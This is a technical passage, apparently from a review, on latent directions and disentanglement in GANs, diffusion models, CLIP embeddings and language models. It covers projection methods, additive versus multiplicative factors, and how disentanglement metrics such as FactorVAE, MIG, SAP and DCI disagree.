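SeFa's gender and glasses rows are identical because SeFa has no glasses direction. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are too small a change to meet SeFa's objective. They write that age and glasses share a direction, but in their table the identical rows are gender and glasses. With labels, InterFaceGAN did find a glasses direction, though moving along it changed the gender score more than the glasses score.

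The side effects are also asymmetric. InterFaceGAN's age edit raised the glasses score by 0.08, while its glasses edit raised the age score by 0.19. The cosine between the two edit directions is the same in either order, so it cannot capture this difference.

SeFa has the advantage where no classifier exists. It found directions for hair style and brightness, which InterFaceGAN could not look for without suitable labels. SeFa scored 0.38 on the classifier test, compared with 0.33 for GANSpace, and users preferred SeFa's edits 59% to 41%. These leads are small and come from a comparison run by SeFa's developers, although SeFa also beat GANSpace in Oldfield and colleagues' test with three attributes.

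### Taking one direction out of another

Shen and colleagues deal with side effects by projection, as in the earlier example of ageing a face without adding glasses. To change the attribute with direction n and preserve the one with direction m, they move the code along

n′ = n − (nᵀm)m.

This vector is perpendicular to m, so under the linear assumption the second score stays the same. The edit also weakens because the overlap of n′ with n is 1 − (nᵀm)². In the model where age and gender had a cosine of 0.49, removing gender leaves about 76% of the original effect on age for the same α.

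To preserve several attributes, one puts their directions in the columns of a matrix M and computes

n′ = [I − M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ]n.

This removes the part of n that can be written as a combination of the other directions. Subtracting the overlaps one at a time would give the same result only if the other directions were perpendicular to each other.

The method assumes that each score is linear in the code and that the fitted vectors are correct. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it also requires the attributes not to share a subspace. If n and m were the same vector, n′ would be zero. They expect this to be rare in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but SeFa's table contains an example.

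Projection also protects only the attributes chosen as conditions. When Shen and colleagues changed a face's gender while holding age and glasses fixed, the hair blended into the background, and they suggest adding a direction for the background. Projection is of little use in StyleGAN's W space because the directions for age and glasses are already almost perpendicular there, yet the two attributes are still entangled (see the first section).

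### Long steps and forbidden combinations

A direction that works well for a small edit can fail for a large one. Shen and colleagues show a ProgGAN face that keeps its identity while its gender changes slightly, then turns into a different person as the code moves further. A likely reason is that the generator was not trained on such codes. When a code's 512 numbers are drawn from a normal distribution, the chance that it lies more than five units from a given boundary is below one in a million.

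Shen and colleagues argue that these failures do not undermine their account of the latent space, because random sampling would almost never produce such codes. That is a fair defence of the analysis, but it does not help someone who wants a strong edit. In their examples, long steps worked better in W than in Z. Turning a head a long way changed the person's skin colour in Z, but the colour stayed more stable in W.

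Härkönen and colleagues found that their wrinkles edit aged adults but had no significant effect on a child, and that lipstick had little or no effect on men. They could make a face more masculine or more childlike, but they could not produce a masculine child. Each edit adds the same vector to every code, so the difference between faces must arise when the generator turns the codes into images. Factors can therefore interact in the images even when they are perfectly additive in the codes.

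Other side effects reflect patterns in the training photographs. Making a car sportier put it on an open road, and turning a dog often opened its mouth. Härkönen and colleagues suggest that car advertisements and dog portraits contain these combinations. A better formula for finding directions may not remove these side effects, because the generator learned the factors together.

### Directions in diffusion models

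In his doctoral thesis, *Deep Generative Models for Faces and Expressions*, René Haas (2023) investigates both whether a multilinear model can divide a latent space into useful subspaces and how to find directions that each change a single attribute. The thesis begins with tensor models of StyleGAN and ends with directions in diffusion models.

A diffusion model has no single obvious latent code. The initial noise is one candidate, but *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the space of noisy images as warped, so a straight line through that space doesn't reliably predict how the picture will change. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues instead used the activations in the middle of the denoising network, where the image has the fewest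 positions and the most channels. Researchers call the space of these activations h-space. In the face model that Haas and colleagues studied, each point in h-space consists of 512 × 8 × 8 = 32,768 numbers for every denoising step.

With labelled examples, they find a direction by subtracting averages:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ (qᵢ⁺ − qᵢ⁻).

Here qᵢ⁺ is the activation of an image with the attribute, such as a smile, and qᵢ⁻ is that of an image without it. A smile direction stabilised after a few examples in h-space but needed more than 200 in the initial noise. Haas and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the facial expression database that the earlier tensor models had factorised with HOSVD.

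PCA on the activations also found directions for pose, gender, age and smile without labels. It missed small local changes, such as closing the eyes. For those, Haas and colleagues took a single image and used an SVD to find the changes in activation that would alter the predicted image most. The directions found from one face had similar effects on others, which is good evidence that directions can transfer.

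They tested projection by editing 100 random faces for each attribute and repeating the experiment ten times. They scored the results with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. In the table, each side effect is the largest change in any attribute other than the intended one.

| Edit | Intended change before | Side effect before | Intended change after | Side effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
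| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

Before projection, three of the five edits changed another attribute more than their own. Afterwards, every edit had its largest effect on the intended attribute, so projection helped. Haas and colleagues conclude that a simple linear projection can disentangle the directions, but two results support only a weaker claim. The age edit's effect on the glasses score barely fell, from 0.40 to 0.38, and the glasses edit's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36. CLIP may not fully separate some of these attributes, so part of the remaining entanglement could come from CLIP rather than from the edits.

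The method also depends on orderly data. PCA directions were harder to interpret for churches and bedrooms than for aligned faces. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) used a different unsupervised method and found many mixed directions, including one that changed both the thickness and the width of handwritten digits. The paper shows only the approximately disentangled directions. *SCALEX* (2025) objects that people still have to inspect such directions by hand, which makes large-scale analysis difficult.

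### Ideal words

CLIP turns each image and each caption into a vector called an embedding, and gives matching pairs similar vectors. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, asked whether the embedding of a phrase such as "a red bike" is the sum of a vector for the colour and a vector for the object. They write

u(colour, object) ≈ u₀ + u(colour) + u(object),

where u₀ is the average embedding of all the combinations. The vector for red is the average embedding of all the red objects minus u₀, and the vector for bike is the average over all the colours minus u₀. With equal weights, these averages give the closest additive approximation in squared error. In statistics they are called main effects, and whatever the sum misses is the interaction. Trager and colleagues call the vectors "ideal words", since they need not equal the embedding of any actual word.

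The averages require every combination, as the HOSVD does. This is easy to meet for text, because a program can quickly write all the captions.

The way CLIP is trained is one reason to expect such sums. In the probability model that Trager and colleagues use, the logarithm of the probability of a caption with an image is the inner product of their embeddings plus a constant. If the caption's embedding is the sum of a colour vector and an object vector, the probability is therefore a product of one term for colour and one for object. They prove that if the image embeddings span the whole space, the caption embeddings are exactly additive if and only if the factors are independent once the image is known. This condition is often roughly true, since a viewer looking at a red bike can judge its colour without knowing that it is a bike.

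Adding one vector per factor fails for "green house", because a greenhouse is usually not green. When an image generator received the embedding of the full phrase, "house" influenced the meaning of "green". When it received the sum of the ideal words for "green" and "house", it drew a house painted green. The sum removes the interaction between the words, which is an improvement only if the user did not want a greenhouse.

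The approximation was accurate enough to be useful for classifying the photographs in MIT-States, each labelled with an attribute and an object. Comparing each photograph with the caption embeddings of all 28,175 possible pairs identified the right pair 7.7% of the time. Replacing each caption embedding with the sum of two ideal words, one for the attribute and one for the object, required only 360 vectors and raised accuracy to 11.5%. On UT Zappos, a collection of shoe photographs, the caption embeddings did better, at 12.4% against 10.8% for the ideal words. All these rates are low, so the experiment supports additivity more as a compact approximation than as an accurate description of CLIP.

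Averaging can also remove an unwanted factor. CLIP was less accurate at telling blond from dark hair for some combinations of hair colour and gender than for others. Trager and colleagues averaged the caption embeddings over gender, which raised accuracy for the worst combination from 72.8% to 83.9% but lowered overall accuracy from 87.6% to 85.5%.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers have extended the idea of directions to large language models. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that these models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in their activations. One piece of evidence is a "truth direction" that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023. A linear classifier could use it to tell true statements from false ones across several topics and datasets.

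Such a classifier shows that one can read a concept from the activations, but adding the vector might still change something other than that concept. This matters for steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its output. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) treats the hypothesis as the foundation of such methods, but accepts that not all representations are perfectly linear.

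Kiho Park and others proposed a stricter definition. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates one of its conditions, causal selectivity, which says that adding a multiple of one attribute's vector must not change the probability of another attribute. This is separate control, the first meaning of "disentangled" given earlier.

The angle between two word vectors is less informative than it looks, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A language model predicts the next word from the inner products of a context vector λ with word vectors γ. Replacing γ with Aγ and λ with A⁻ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A, leaves these inner products and the model's predictions unchanged, but it can change the angles between word vectors considerably. For instance, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but one choice of A maps them to (1, 0) and (1, 1),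 which are 45 degrees apart. Park and colleagues' "causal inner product" chooses A so that the geometry reflects which concepts can vary separately.

Projection has the same problem, because n − (nᵀm)m depends on which vectors count as perpendicular. In a GAN's Z space, the normal distribution provides a natural choice, but W has no equivalent. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes more generally that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Evidence for one of these claims need not support another.

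### Do embeddings split into sums?

*Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) tests additivity more directly by leaving out one item at a time and predicting its embedding by adding vectors for its attributes. The paper reports substantial additive structure in embeddings of words, sentences and graphs, but some predictions were far off.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that additivity is necessary. They consider k attributes, each with two values and its own linear classifier. Classifiers trained on any permitted selection of combinations must recognise the attributes in all the others, and must give the same probabilities whichever selection was used. One permitted selection contains only k + 1 combinations: a starting point and the k versions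 that each change one attribute. They prove that, under standard training, an embedding that meets these requirements must be a sum of one vector per attribute, and the changes for different attributes must be perpendicular.

The result gives a principled reason to expect latent directions, but it requires identical probabilities, a demanding condition that the paper calls an idealisation. The additive structure was only partial in three families of vision models (CLIP, SigLIP and DINO). Models with more additive structure did better on unseen combinations, as the theory suggests, but this correlation does not show that additivity caused the improvement.

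Scenes with several objects expose a limit. Suppose an embedding is just a sum of vectors for the colours and shapes present. A red cube beside a blue sphere gives

u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(sphere),

and a blue cube beside a red sphere gives exactly the same sum. No classifier could tell the scenes apart.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, tested whether CLIP instead adds one vector per whole object, such as one for "red cube" and another for "blue sphere". They estimated each object's vector by averaging the embeddings of all the scenes that contain it, then measured R², the share of the variation in the embeddings that the sums reproduce. They repeated the test with a separate vector for each position an object could take.

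| Data | Model | R², one vector per object | R², one vector per object and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | "Random" baseline | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Captions | CLIP | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Images (PUG:SPARE) | "Random" baseline | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Images (PUG:SPARE) | CLIP | 0.75 | 0.84 |

CLIP scores well above the baseline, but the baseline is so high that a value of 0.5 would be weak evidence of additivity. Even a value of 0.9 would not rule out multiplication. In the first small table, where a smile triples everyone's code, the best additive approximation is off by 0.5 in every cell but still accounts for 93% of the variation around the mean.

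Editing embeddings gives this view firmer support. The researchers subtracted one object's vector from a scene's embedding and added the vector of an object that differed in one property. For CLIP embeddings of CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes, a classifier labelled the edited embedding correctly 98% of the time. Adding vectors therefore works well when each vector represents a whole object.

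The hard step is getting from "red" and "cube" to the vector for a red cube. Uselis and colleagues found that a simple neural network could not learn this step for CLIP, which seems to encode each combination largely as a separate case. They also trained smaller models from scratch on artificial scenes. With enough combinations in the training data, these models could match colours to shapes in unseen objects by combining the two properties multiplicatively.

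## The view that disentanglement must be measured against known factors

Many comparisons of latent directions depend on human choices or on classifiers that may be wrong. For example, Oldfield and colleagues selected directions by eye, and Haas and colleagues used CLIP as a classifier. If no one knows the true factors behind an image, a classifier's mistake looks the same as a side effect of the edit.

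A stricter test uses images that a program drew from recorded settings. dSprites contains 737,280 small pictures of a square, an ellipse or a heart, in every combination of six sizes, 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions. 3D Shapes contains 480,000 pictures of an object in a room, with every combination of floor colour, wall colour, object colour, size, shape and viewing angle. Both collections are complete, like the table of Anna, Ben and Chloe, so their factors are uncorrelated. An encoder turns each picture into a latent code, and a formula compares the codes with the settings.

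The resulting score covers the whole code, including coordinates that nobody would have chosen to display. It also lets researchers rank hundreds of trained models, which would be impractical by eye. However, someone has to choose the factors, and a picture may not reveal all of them. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no encoder can fully recover its orientation. Photographs of real people come with no list of known factors, so a high score on dSprites is only indirect evidence about a face generator.

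### Four scores

*Measuring Disentanglement* describes four widely used scores that compare the data's M factors v₁, …, v_M with the d coordinates z₁, …, z_d of each code.

Hyunjik Kim and Andriy Mnih proposed the FactorVAE score in 2018, together with a VAE of the same name. One computes it as follows:

1. Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over the whole dataset.
2. Choose a factor i and a value for it at random, and draw a batch of pictures that share this value but differ in everything else.
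3. Find the coordinate j with the smallest variance in the batch.
4. Repeat this for many batches, and let n(i, j) be the number of times that factor i led to coordinate j.

The score is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only j and names the factor that most often led to it:

FactorVAE score = Σⱼ maxᵢ n(i, j) / Σᵢⱼ n(i, j).

Guessing would score about 1/M.

The mutual information gap (MIG) uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(v) measures the uncertainty about a factor, and the mutual information I(v, z) measures how much of it disappears once the coordinate z is known. After sorting the values of v and z into bins, one computes

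I(v, z) = Σ P(v, z) log [P(v, z) / (P(v)P(z))],

with the sum running over all pairs of bins. If z★ is the coordinate with the most information about factor vᵢ, and z° the one with the second most, then

MIG = (1/M) Σᵢ [I(vᵢ, z★) − I(vᵢ, z°)] / H(vᵢ).

SAP, the attribute predictability score, replaces mutual information with prediction. For a continuous factor, S(i, j) is the share of the variation in factor i (R²) that a linear regression on coordinate j alone explains. For a categorical factor, it is the accuracy of a decision tree. SAP is again the average gap between the best and second-best coordinates:

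SAP = (1/M) Σᵢ [S(i, ★) − S(i, °)].

DCI scores disentanglement, completeness and informativeness separately. It trains a model to predict each factor from all the coordinates together, and records the importance R(i, j) of coordinate j for factor i. If the model is a lasso regression, which penalises large weights, the importance is the size of the weight. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has its own measure of importance.

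To score the disentanglement of coordinate j, one divides its importances by their sum, so that they become shares p(i, j) that add up to one over the factors. Then

Dⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ p(i, j) log_M p(i, j).

This equals 1 if the coordinate helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to coordinates with greater total importance. Completeness swaps the roles. The shares q(i, j) now add up to one over the coordinates, and

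Cᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ q(i, j) log_d q(i, j).

Informativeness measures how accurately the model predicts the factors. *Measuring Disentanglement* computes it as 1 − 6 × MSE, where MSE is the mean squared error for factors scaled between 0 and 1. The mean squared difference between two random numbers in that range is 1/6, so random predictions score zero.

All four scores concern the second meaning of "disentangled", separate coordinates, but they test different parts of it. The FactorVAE score and DCI disentanglement measure modularity, meaning that each coordinate follows only one factor. MIG, SAP and DCI completeness measure compactness, meaning that each factor affects only one coordinate. MIG and SAP are high only if that coordinate also predicts the factor well, so they mix compactness with explicitness, which DCI informativeness measures separately.

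The four metrics do not measure separate control because, unlike the off-diagonal score of Oldfield and colleagues, none involves changing a code and examining the new picture. They also do not measure statistical independence, because none involves comparing the coordinates with one another.

### Rotating the axes

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model's person subspace has two coordinates, and the known factors are jaw width and skin tone. DCI finds these importances:

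| | Jaw width | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second coordinate | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first coordinate's disentanglement is

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531.

The second coordinate has the same shares in reverse, so the overall score is also 0.531. If all four entries were 0.5, the score would be 1 + log₂ 0.5 = 0.

A rotation of about 6.3 degrees can produce the first of these matrices. Suppose the two coordinates originally equal the two factors, which are independent and have equal variance, and the axes are then rotated by an angle θ. A linear regression that recovers either factor needs weights of size cos θ and sin θ, which are in the ratio 9 to 1 at about 6.3 degrees. For the same rotation, SAP is cos²θ − sin²θ. The FactorVAE score does not change until θ reaches 45 degrees, because the coordinate closest to the fixed factor always varies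 least.

| Rotation | FactorVAE score | SAP | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6.3° | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 30° | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The subspace is the same in every row, so it contains the same information about the person, and a linear formula can still recover both factors exactly. One can also still change jaw width alone by moving along a slanted direction. The scores fall only because the axes no longer line up with the two labels.

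Tensor methods return a subspace for each mode, and the HOSVD does not align the basis vectors for people with attributes such as jaw width or skin tone. A low DCI score on those labels would therefore not show that the method had mixed the person with the expression.

The result changes if "person" counts as a single factor, because every coordinate in the person subspace then predicts only the person. DCI disentanglement therefore stays at 1 however the axes are rotated. The compactness scores can still fall, because a rotation may spread the information over more coordinates. *Measuring Disentanglement* shows the effect with codes that store each of four angles twice. With a random forest, DCI disentanglement was 1.0 and completeness was 0.7, while MIG and SAP were both zero. With a lasso, completeness was 1.0, probably because the regression could give the second copy no weight.

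MIG was also zero when the codes stored the cosine and sine of each angle. This pair often represents an angle better than a single number, which jumps from 360 degrees back to zero. For reasons like this, compactness is less important than modularity in many applications, according to the review.

*Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) defines a measure that suits tensor models better because it can treat a block of coordinates as one unit. The measure holds one factor fixed, varies the others, and computes the variance of the fixed factor's block. If the variance is zero for every factor, the code is perfectly modular. Rotating the axes within a block preserves the distances between codes, so it does not change this variance.

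A code that never changes would also pass the test, so Zhang and Sugiyama measure informativeness separately. An HOSVD would pass automatically for the people in its own table, as with the zero scatter of TensorFaces, so the test is useful only on photographs outside the table.

### Where the scores disagree

*Measuring Disentanglement* tested whether the choice of score affects which model a researcher would select. For each of two collections of pictures, it trained 36 versions of β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable penalty on the code, and ranked them by each score. Some pairs of scores produced similar rankings, but many agreed only weakly, and some tended to reverse each other's order. Even scores designed to measure the same property could lead to different choices. The review notes similar results in other work, including the study by Locatello and colleagues, where five of six scores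 agreed on dSprites but only mildly on more realistic data.

These rankings cannot show which score is right, because no one knows how well a trained model has separated the factors. The review also constructed codes directly from eight independent factors. When it replaced a perfect code with pure noise, most scores fell to about zero, but DCI disentanglement and completeness stayed above 0.3 when computed with a lasso. A regression on noise still assigns some weights, and the lasso's penalty makes them uneven, so random coordinates look specialised. This could mislead a researcher who reads DCI disentanglement without informativeness.

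In another experiment, each coordinate gradually became a blend of two factors. Z-diff, an older score related to the FactorVAE score, remained perfect even when both factors had equal weight. The review identifies this as a weakness of all scores that hold factors fixed, and the rotation example shows how it can arise. Several other scores fell to zero as soon as a coordinate depended equally on two factors, so they could not distinguish this from a coordinate that depended on all eight. DCI can distinguish the two cases because its formula gives 1 − log₈ 2 = 0.67 for an even split between two of eight factors and zero for an even split between all eight.

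Zhang and Sugiyama also constructed codes with known defects. The table shows four of them.

| Code | FactorVAE score | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Rotated | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| "Complement" | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The entangled code scores far higher than the rotated code on the FactorVAE metric but lower on DCI disentanglement. The rotated code retains all the information, yet its FactorVAE score is no better than the constant code's. The "complement" code fails Zhang and Sugiyama's test of modularity but gets perfect scores on MIG and DCI disentanglement. This is unsurprising for MIG, which does not test modularity directly, but it is a more serious failure for DCI disentanglement.

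*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) reached a similar conclusion by analysing the scores mathematically. It argues that existing scores do not reliably rate disentangled codes high and entangled codes low, partly because their designers had different characteristics in mind.

The disagreement also affects current research. Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues (2026), in *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations*, trained models to separate what someone says from who is speaking. On TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, their models had higher DCI disentanglement than ordinary VAEs, PCA and ICA, but a lower modularity score. Both are meant to measure modularity. For a coordinate z whose most closely related factor is v★, the modularity score is

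1 − Σ I(vᵢ, z)² / [(M − 1) I(v★, z)²],

with the sum running over the other factors. One possible reason for the conflict is that this score counts every coordinate equally, whereas DCI gives little weight to coordinates that hardly help to predict anything. The claim that these models disentangle speech better therefore depends partly on the choice of score.

### Correlated factors

The controlled experiments in *Measuring Disentanglement* use only independent factors, but the height and weight example from the first section lets us work out how correlation affects the scores. In that example, a and b give separate control but have a correlation of 0.5, while a and c are independent but entangled.

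| Code | FactorVAE score | SAP | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b (separate control) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| a and c (independent) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

SAP gives both codes the same score, 0.75, for different reasons. In the first code, b explains 25% of the variation in height only because tall people tend to be heavier, so the gap is 0.75 for both height and weight. In the second code, the gap is 1 for height but only 0.5 for weight, because c explains 75% of the variation in weight and a explains 25%. The FactorVAE score is also the same for both codes. When weight is fixed in the second code, c still varies less than a, so the classifier always identifies the right factor.

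DCI distinguishes the two codes because its regression uses both coordinates at once. In the first code, b adds nothing to the prediction of height once a is known, so its coefficient is zero. In the second code, predicting weight requires both a and c. The figures assume a linear regression with a negligible penalty, and a random forest could divide the importance differently.

Correlation between factors lowers MIG even for a perfect code. If each of two coordinates equals a different factor, the gap for the first factor is 1 − I(v₁, v₂)/H(v₁). For two binary factors that each take either value half the time and agree in 80% of the images, MIG is 0.72. Researchers can allow for this ceiling when comparing models on one dataset, but comparing MIG across datasets with different correlations would be misleading.

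When factors are correlated, a better formula cannot remove the whole problem, because researchers still have to decide which property they want before they choose a score. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, measure alignment by adding up the correlations between each coordinate and its own factor. They prove that requiring uncorrelated coordinates can lower the best possible alignment, and that requiring each coordinate to be uncorrelated with every other factor can lower it further. For height and weight, the best total is 2 without either requirement, 1.93 with uncorrelated coordinates, and 1.73 when each coordinate must be uncorrelated with the other factor. A score that rewards coordinates for correlating with only one factor can therefore rank a code higher even though it follows the factors less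 closely.

### Scores that need no labels

Because most real data have no list of true factors, researchers have also proposed scores that use only the trained model. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) introduce one such score, the latent space separation index, in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*. The index measures whether different latent coordinates affect different parts of the output, such as different pixels or spreadsheet columns.

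The main version moves one coordinate through a range of values while the others stay fixed, decodes each code, and records the variance of every output feature. It averages the results over many examples and several training runs, after matching up the coordinates from different runs. This gives each coordinate k a list Aₖ of its effects on all the features. The index is

c₁c₂ × Σ ‖Aₖ − Aⱼ‖₁ / Σ (‖Aₖ‖₁ + ‖Aⱼ‖₁),

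with both sums running over all pairs of coordinates. The notation ‖·‖₁ means the sum of absolute values. The factor c₁ is the share of features on which some coordinate has a strong effect, and c₂ lowers the index if a few coordinates account for most of the effects.

For a picture with four pixels, the lists (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) give an index of 1, and two identical lists give 0. The index can rank a code that mixes the true factors above one that separates them. Suppose the true factors are a picture's overall brightness B and its balance of light D, so that the left half has brightness B + D and the right half B − D. A code with B and D as its coordinates separates the factors perfectly, but its index is 0 because each coordinate changes every pixel equally. A code with one coordinate for each half mixes the factors evenly, but its index is 1.

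Faces pose the same difficulty, because identity, expression and lighting change many of the same pixels. Across the six kinds of VAE that Lang and colleagues tested, the highest index was 0.891 on a simulated 15-column table but only 0.116 on CelebA. A low index on faces may therefore reflect overlapping factors as much as a poor latent code.

Lang and colleagues compared the index with known factors only on simulated tables. They report that it rose consistently with the FactorVAE score, but on the 15-column table β-VAE had the lowest index, 0.366, and the third-highest FactorVAE score, 0.89. The FactorVAE scores varied considerably between runs, so this exception could be due to chance. A greater concern is that the same kind of model scored 0.906 on a second version of the index, which uses regression to relate the codes to the features.

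Yavuz and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix*, instead look for redundancy between coordinates. Their index starts with the correlation r between each pair of coordinates over n examples and converts it to

s = √(n − 3) × artanh(r).

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, these values should approximately follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The index is the energy distance between the observed values and that distribution:

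2E|S − G| − E|S − S′| − E|G − G′|.

Here S and S′ are random draws from the observed values, G and G′ are random draws from the normal distribution, and E is the average. A distance of zero means the correlations look like sampling noise.

This index can detect correlation between pairs of coordinates, so it partly tests statistical independence, the third meaning of "disentangled". It misses some kinds of dependence. For example, the cosine and sine of an angle drawn uniformly from a full circle are uncorrelated, although each determines the other up to sign. The index also provides no evidence about which factors the coordinates represent. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, they stay uncorrelated under any rotation, so the index cannot distinguish a disentangled code from a rotated one that mixes the factors. In the example of height and weight, a and b would score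 worse because they are correlated, even though they are the coordinates that give separate control.

The paper's pseudocode instead takes the off-diagonal entries of a learned matrix, which describe how strongly the coordinates influence each other, and rescales them to a standard spread before comparing them with the normal distribution. Multiplying all these entries by ten would leave the result unchanged, so this version can detect that the entries are not normally distributed, but not whether they are large.

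Yavuz and Yanikoglu compared their index with classification accuracy and reconstruction error, but not with known factors. Low redundancy usually accompanied good performance, but their most accurate two-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, had high redundancy in its first layer, so they conclude that some redundancy can help. They also found the estimate stable only with about 96 or more coordinates, which makes it unsuitable for most VAEs with ten or 20. The speech models of Ziogas and colleagues show why low correlation is a poor substitute for known factors. On TIMIT, the coordinates found by PCA, ICA and ordinary VAEs were slightly less correlated than those of their models, but had lower DCI disentanglement.

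## Whether factors add or multiply inside trained networks

If one smile vector works equally well for Anna, Ben and Chloe, person and expression add in the latent code. If the right vector depends on the person, the two factors interact, and multiplication is the simplest kind of interaction. The disentanglement scores cannot distinguish these cases, because they compare codes with known factors, and a code with a separate coordinate for every factor can still produce images in which the factors interact.

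### Main effects and interaction

Any complete table with two factors splits into four parts:

w(i, j) = m + p(i) + e(j) + c(i, j).

Here w(i, j) is the code of person i with expression j, and m is the mean of all the codes. The main effects are the person effect p(i), which is person i's average code minus m, and the expression effect e(j), which is the average code for expression j minus m. The interaction c(i, j) is the remainder, w(i, j) − m − p(i) − e(j).

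The vector that takes person i from neutral to smiling is then

e(smile) − e(neutral) + c(i, smile) − c(i, neutral).

The first two terms are the same for everyone, so if the interaction is zero, one smile vector works for everyone. Otherwise, the last two terms make the vector vary from person to person.

The two small tables used earlier show both cases. In the additive one, a smile adds 2 to each person's code, taking Anna from 1 to 3 and Ben from 2 to 4. The mean is 2.5, the person effects are −0.5 and 0.5, and the expression effects are −1 and 1. Adding the mean and the two relevant effects reproduces every entry exactly. Ben's smile, for example, is 2.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.

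In the other table, a smile triples each person's code, taking Anna from 1 to 3 and Ben from 2 to 6. The mean is now 3, the person effects are −1 and 1, and the expression effects are −1.5 and 1.5. The mean plus these effects misses every entry by half a unit, so the interaction is 0.5 for Anna's neutral face and Ben's smile, and −0.5 for the other two. The main effects alone give a smile vector of 3 for both people, but with the interaction it is 2 for Anna and 4 for Ben.

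The squares of the four parts add up separately, which makes it possible to say how much of the variation each one accounts for:

| Table | Person | Expression | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smile adds 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| A smile triples | 4 | 9 | 1 |

A small share of interaction can still spoil an edit, because most of the variation in a table of faces comes from differences between people and the average effect of each expression. When a smile triples the code, interaction makes up only 1/14 of the variation around the mean, or about 7%, but the shared smile vector is 50% too long for Anna and 25% too short for Ben.

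### Additive and rank-one tables

The HOSVD of the tripling table has one core entry, while that of the other table has two, so the table with the interaction has the simpler core. When each cell holds one number, a two-by-two table is additive if its two diagonals have the same sum, and it has rank one if they have the same product.

| Table | Sums of the diagonals | Products of the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
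| A smile adds 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 × 4 = 4 and 3 × 2 = 6 |
| A smile triples | 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 × 6 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6 |

A table can pass both tests only if one of the factors has no effect. If each entry is a product a(i)b(j), the two diagonal sums differ by (a(1) − a(2))(b(1) − b(2)), which is zero only if the two people or the two expressions have the same value.

A multilinear model can represent factors that add as well as factors that multiply. If each person has the parameters (1, a) and each expression has (1, b), a core tensor that keeps the products a × 1 and 1 × b gives the sum a + b, while one that keeps only a × b gives their product. A good fit by a tensor model is therefore no evidence that the factors multiply.

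Whether factors add or multiply also depends on the scale of measurement. If a smile triples the code, from 1 to 3 for Anna and from 2 to 6 for Ben, it adds 1.10 to the logarithm of both. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same step to extend its results on sums to products. This step requires knowing the right transformation in advance, and a logarithm requires positive numbers, which latent codes often are not. If smiling raises Anna's code and lowers Ben's, no rescaling that preserves order can make the factors add. A claim that factors add has to specify whether they do so in the latent code, in the activations of some layer, or in the pixels.

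### Emotion edits without the fitted model

The main evidence that factors add in StyleGAN's latent code comes from researchers who set out to use a tensor model. Haas and colleagues (2022) conclude that editing an expression does not require fitting the tensor model to the face. Instead, they add averaged emotion vectors to the code. These vectors are weighted sums of main effects and omit each person's own interaction terms.

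Their reason was mostly practical, since fitting the model to a new face loses detail. To measure the loss, Haas and colleagues left one person out of the database, built the model from the others, and fitted it to the missing person's codes. They also tried a looser version. The ordinary model multiplies the parameters for person, expression, intensity and rotation:

Q(j, k, l, m) = p(j) e(k) q(l) r(m).

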